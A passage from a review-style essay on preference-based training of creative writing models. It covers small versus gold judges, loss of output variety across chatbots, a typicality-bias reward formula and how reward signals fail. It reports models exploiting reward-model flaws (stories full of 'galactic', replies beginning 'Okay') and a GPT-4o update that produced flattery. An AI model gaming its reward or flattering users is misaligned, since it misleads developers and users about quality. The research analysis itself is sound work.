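The gold judge then labelled more pairs of human-written stories. The researchers used these labels to train smaller judges, which they then used to train writing models. For each prompt, a writing model produced two stories, a small judge picked one, and training made the model more likely to write stories like it. Every ten steps, the researchers had both the small judge and the gold judge compare the latest stories with others, and converted the results into Elo ratings, the scale used for chess players. Elo is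 the Bradley-Terry model in different units, and a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of being preferred.

Some of the small judges reasoned before choosing, and others answered at once. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the gold judge gave a higher peak rating to the writing model trained with the judge that answered at once. Even among versions of the same judge, accuracy on a fixed set of stories was a poor guide to how good the resulting writing model would be. A version that was 79.2% accurate produced a writing model that the gold judge rated higher than the one produced by a later, 82.3% accurate version. The researchers trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so the results don't show that reasoning itself caused the lower peak ratings.

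In one run with a reasoning judge, the writing model's gold rating climbed to 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, that drop means the gold judge would choose a story from the best version over one from the final version about 85% of the time. A writing model whose judge had no special training on stories finished higher, at 542.

These curves show that a writing model can drift away from the gold judge's preferences even when the judge used to train it learned from the gold judge's labels. They can't show that the stories first got better and then got worse, because the gold judge had learned which human-written stories win votes on Reddit, and the researchers didn't have people check whether its judgments held for model-written stories. The researchers also used a different language model to compare the best outputs of the two methods. The method the gold judge had favoured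 won 42 of 80 comparisons, about what chance would produce.

The stories give reason to doubt the gold judge. In one setting, when the gold judge rated the writing model most highly, 94% of the model's stories began with the same line. Reddit readers who kept seeing that line would probably stop upvoting the stories.

There is better evidence that some training of this kind helps. In Li and colleagues' study, human annotators compared stories the model wrote before and after reinforcement learning. They preferred the later stories in 72.4% of comparisons and the earlier ones in 17.5%. They also preferred the trained model's stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's, by 59.1% to 25.4%. But the annotators didn't judge stories from other stages of training, so nobody knows whether they would have preferred a version with less or more training.

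### Whether models are losing variety

Thousands of stories with the same first line are an extreme case of homogeneity. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for homogeneity in models that people already use. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,070 open-ended queries from real conversations with chatbots. Each query has many possible good answers, and more than half ask for creative content. The researchers had more than 70 models each answer 100 of the queries, 50 times per query, with settings that allow a lot of random variation. They report 25 of the models in detail.

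To compare answers, they converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. Answers to unrelated queries typically had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is the maximum. When one model answered the same query 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models' answers to the same query were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both advertised a phone case with the words "Elevate your iPhone with our". The 25 models' metaphors about time seemed to form two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

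Jiang and colleagues also tested whether automatic judges can handle queries with many good answers. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, and 25 people compare each of 500 pairs. The raters often disagreed. Reward models and language-model judges matched the average human ratings less well when the answers were similar in quality or when the raters disagreed.

This is partly due to chance. If several answers are about equally good, their order depends largely on which 25 people happened to rate them, and no judge can predict that. But it is still a problem for training, because tiny differences in score can make one answer crowd out others that are just as good, as with the 20 equally good novels.

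Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that comparing answers to unrelated queries sets too low a standard. Two answers to the same query share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. The researchers measured the similarity between answers that express different ideas in response to the same query, and found it was typically 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs were above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. In the original study, 61% of pairs were above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat themselves, but much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured comes from answering the same question.

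The two clusters were also misleading, because the original chart reduced the embeddings to two dimensions. Schaeffer and colleagues went through 2,150 of the original answers and recorded what each compared time to. A river appeared in 90% of them, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%, followed by many rarer comparisons. This breakdown hardly makes the models look more varied. In a new test with 15 more recent models, the river still appeared in 80.5% of answers. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so it exaggerates how similar the models' answers are.

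Nobody knows how varied people's answers would be, and this is the most important gap in the evidence. The river has been a metaphor for time since Heraclitus, so people might choose it nearly as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but didn't use the results because they suspected that language models had written most of them. The evidence so far can't establish that models are less varied than people, but it does suggest that if a million people ask a chatbot for a metaphor about time, most of them will get a river.

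### Why training favours the familiar

Learning from preferences is only one possible cause of this sameness. Nik Khah and Bahreini also measured how predictable their models' stories were at each stage of training, using a model from the other family to estimate how surprising each word was. The trained models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising than the base model's in one family and 24% to 25% less surprising in the other. Nearly all of the drop came when the models learned to imitate example answers, before they had learned from any preferences. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) shows that imitation can instead leave a model more varied than its examples. According to the paper, preference training reduces variety more consistently.

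Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute some of that reduction to the raters. Like Cutting's students, people tend to prefer what is familiar, and also what is easy to take in. If raters usually choose the more typical of two equally good answers, a reward model will learn to give typical answers extra credit. Zhang and colleagues call this *typicality bias* and write the reward for an answer y, leaving out a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, as

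r(y) = u(y) + α log p(y)

Here u(y) is how good the answer really is. The probability that the base model would produce it, p(y), serves as a measure of how typical it is, and α is the strength of the raters' bias. Training usually also includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving too far from the base model. The best balance between reward and penalty is a model that produces each answer with a probability proportional to

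p(y)^γ × e^(u(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If the raters have no bias, α is 0 and γ is 1, so equally good answers stay as common as they were. If α is positive, γ is greater than 1, and the most common answers become more common.

Suppose a base model compares time to a river in 50% of its answers, to a thief in 30% and to a weaver in 20%, and that the three metaphors are equally good. Let α be 0.2. If β is 0.1, γ is 3. Cubing the three probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum, 0.16, gives the new ones:

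| Metaphor | Base model | β = 0.1, γ = 3 | β = 0.04, γ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 50% | 78% | 95% |
| Thief | 30% | 17% | 4% |
| Weaver | 20% | 5% | 0.4% |

The raters' bias is the same in the last two columns, but it has more effect in the last one because the penalty for diverging from the base model is weaker.

A modest difference in quality can offset the bias. With γ at 3, the weaver would become as common as the river if its true score were about 0.27 higher, enough to win only 57% of comparisons by unbiased raters.

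The same formula shows that training can greatly reduce variety even if raters have no bias. Suppose a base model produces two metaphors equally often, and 60% of readers prefer the first. The reward model will then score the first about 0.4 higher. With β at 0.1, the trained model will produce the first metaphor 98% of the time. With β at 1, it will do so 60% of the time, matching the share of readers who prefer it. Developers can therefore keep the minority's favourite by using a stronger penalty (a higher β), but the model will then also learn less from comparisons in which one text really is much better.

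The evidence for the bias comes from ratings of chatbot answers. *Verbalized Sampling* looks at 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, and finds that they tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model measured typicality. These estimates can't be used in the formula above, because they are based on the average probability per word rather than the probability of the whole answer. Some of the preference could also be for clarity, since the clearer of two equally correct answers may be more typical. The raters were judging helpfulness, so the bias could be weaker or stronger when people judge poems.

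Bias is also harder to define with poems. The formula separates how good an answer really is from how familiar it is. If taste is each person's own and Ana enjoys familiar phrases, then familiarity is part of what makes a poem good for her. On Hume's view, her enjoyment may be a sign that she hasn't read enough, since practised readers tire of phrases that beginners find striking. Chakrabarty and colleagues' trained readers, who were put off by clichés, might show a much smaller typicality bias than general readers, or even a preference for less typical phrasing. Measuring α separately for the two groups would test this.

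Nik Khah and Bahreini found little sign that models that write predictably also prefer predictable writing when they act as judges. By their best estimate, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable of two stories had grown by as much as one percentage point when asked which was better. The data can't rule out a shift of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

Some of the lost variety is easy to recover. Zhang and colleagues asked a model for several answers and the probability of each, which made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that asking for many answers at once without probabilities works about as well, so stating the probabilities may not be what helps. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers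 fell from 48% to about 35%, though the number of different ideas didn't clearly increase.

It is less clear whether the more varied answers are as good. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) describes a way to train models for variety, and annotators found its model more creative than an ordinary one 70.3% of the time. But the annotators agreed on quality less often than chance would predict, so the researchers dropped those judgments and relied on automatic scores.

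### How votes, expert ratings and rubrics fail

Training on votes led to "galactic" stories in Baldo and colleagues' experiment and flattery in OpenAI's update to GPT-4o. Training on experts' preferences can cause similar problems. Baldo and colleagues repeated their experiment by training a model to reply to patients, using a reward model that had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. Again, the reward model's scores rose while results on an outside test fell, from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%.

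The psychologists presumably didn't want every reply to begin that way. Their expertise didn't prevent it, because training exploited flaws in a reward model's imitation of their judgment. Experts who agree with one another should be easier to imitate, which is a good reason to have trained readers judge prose. Yet even Li and colleagues' best reward model disagreed with the screenwriters on nearly a third of pairs, so training could still exploit many errors.

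Rubrics make the exploitation easier to see. If a writing model learns to put a smell in every elegy, the developer can find the criterion responsible and change it. With a reward model, the developer may not notice that a word like "galactic" earns points until the stories are full of it. But a rubric contains only what its authors thought to write down, while a reward model can learn qualities that nobody has managed to describe. A shared rubric doesn't guarantee agreement either. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists used one to rate models' answers and still agreed poorly.

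Their own method combines the two approaches. The reward model scores the stories for quality, and a changing list of rules penalizes tricks. This fits Sibley's view that rules can exclude a description but can't establish that a work deserves one. The method drops a penalty once the sampled stories no longer trigger it.

None of these studies trains the same writing model separately on votes, expert ratings and a rubric, and then has the same people read the results. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) comes closest for rubrics. Three experts compared 500 pairs of stories, each with one story from a model trained with rubrics and one from a baseline model, and any two experts agreed on 77% to 85% of them. That much agreement makes a direct comparison of the three methods worthwhile.

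Such a comparison would need to move each model equally far from its starting point, because a training signal can look safe when it has hardly changed the model. General and trained readers would judge stories from several stages of each run without knowing which method produced them. They would also need to read the stories in batches, because someone who read only one story from the end of Baldo and colleagues' run might have enjoyed it without knowing that the next nine were also galactic.
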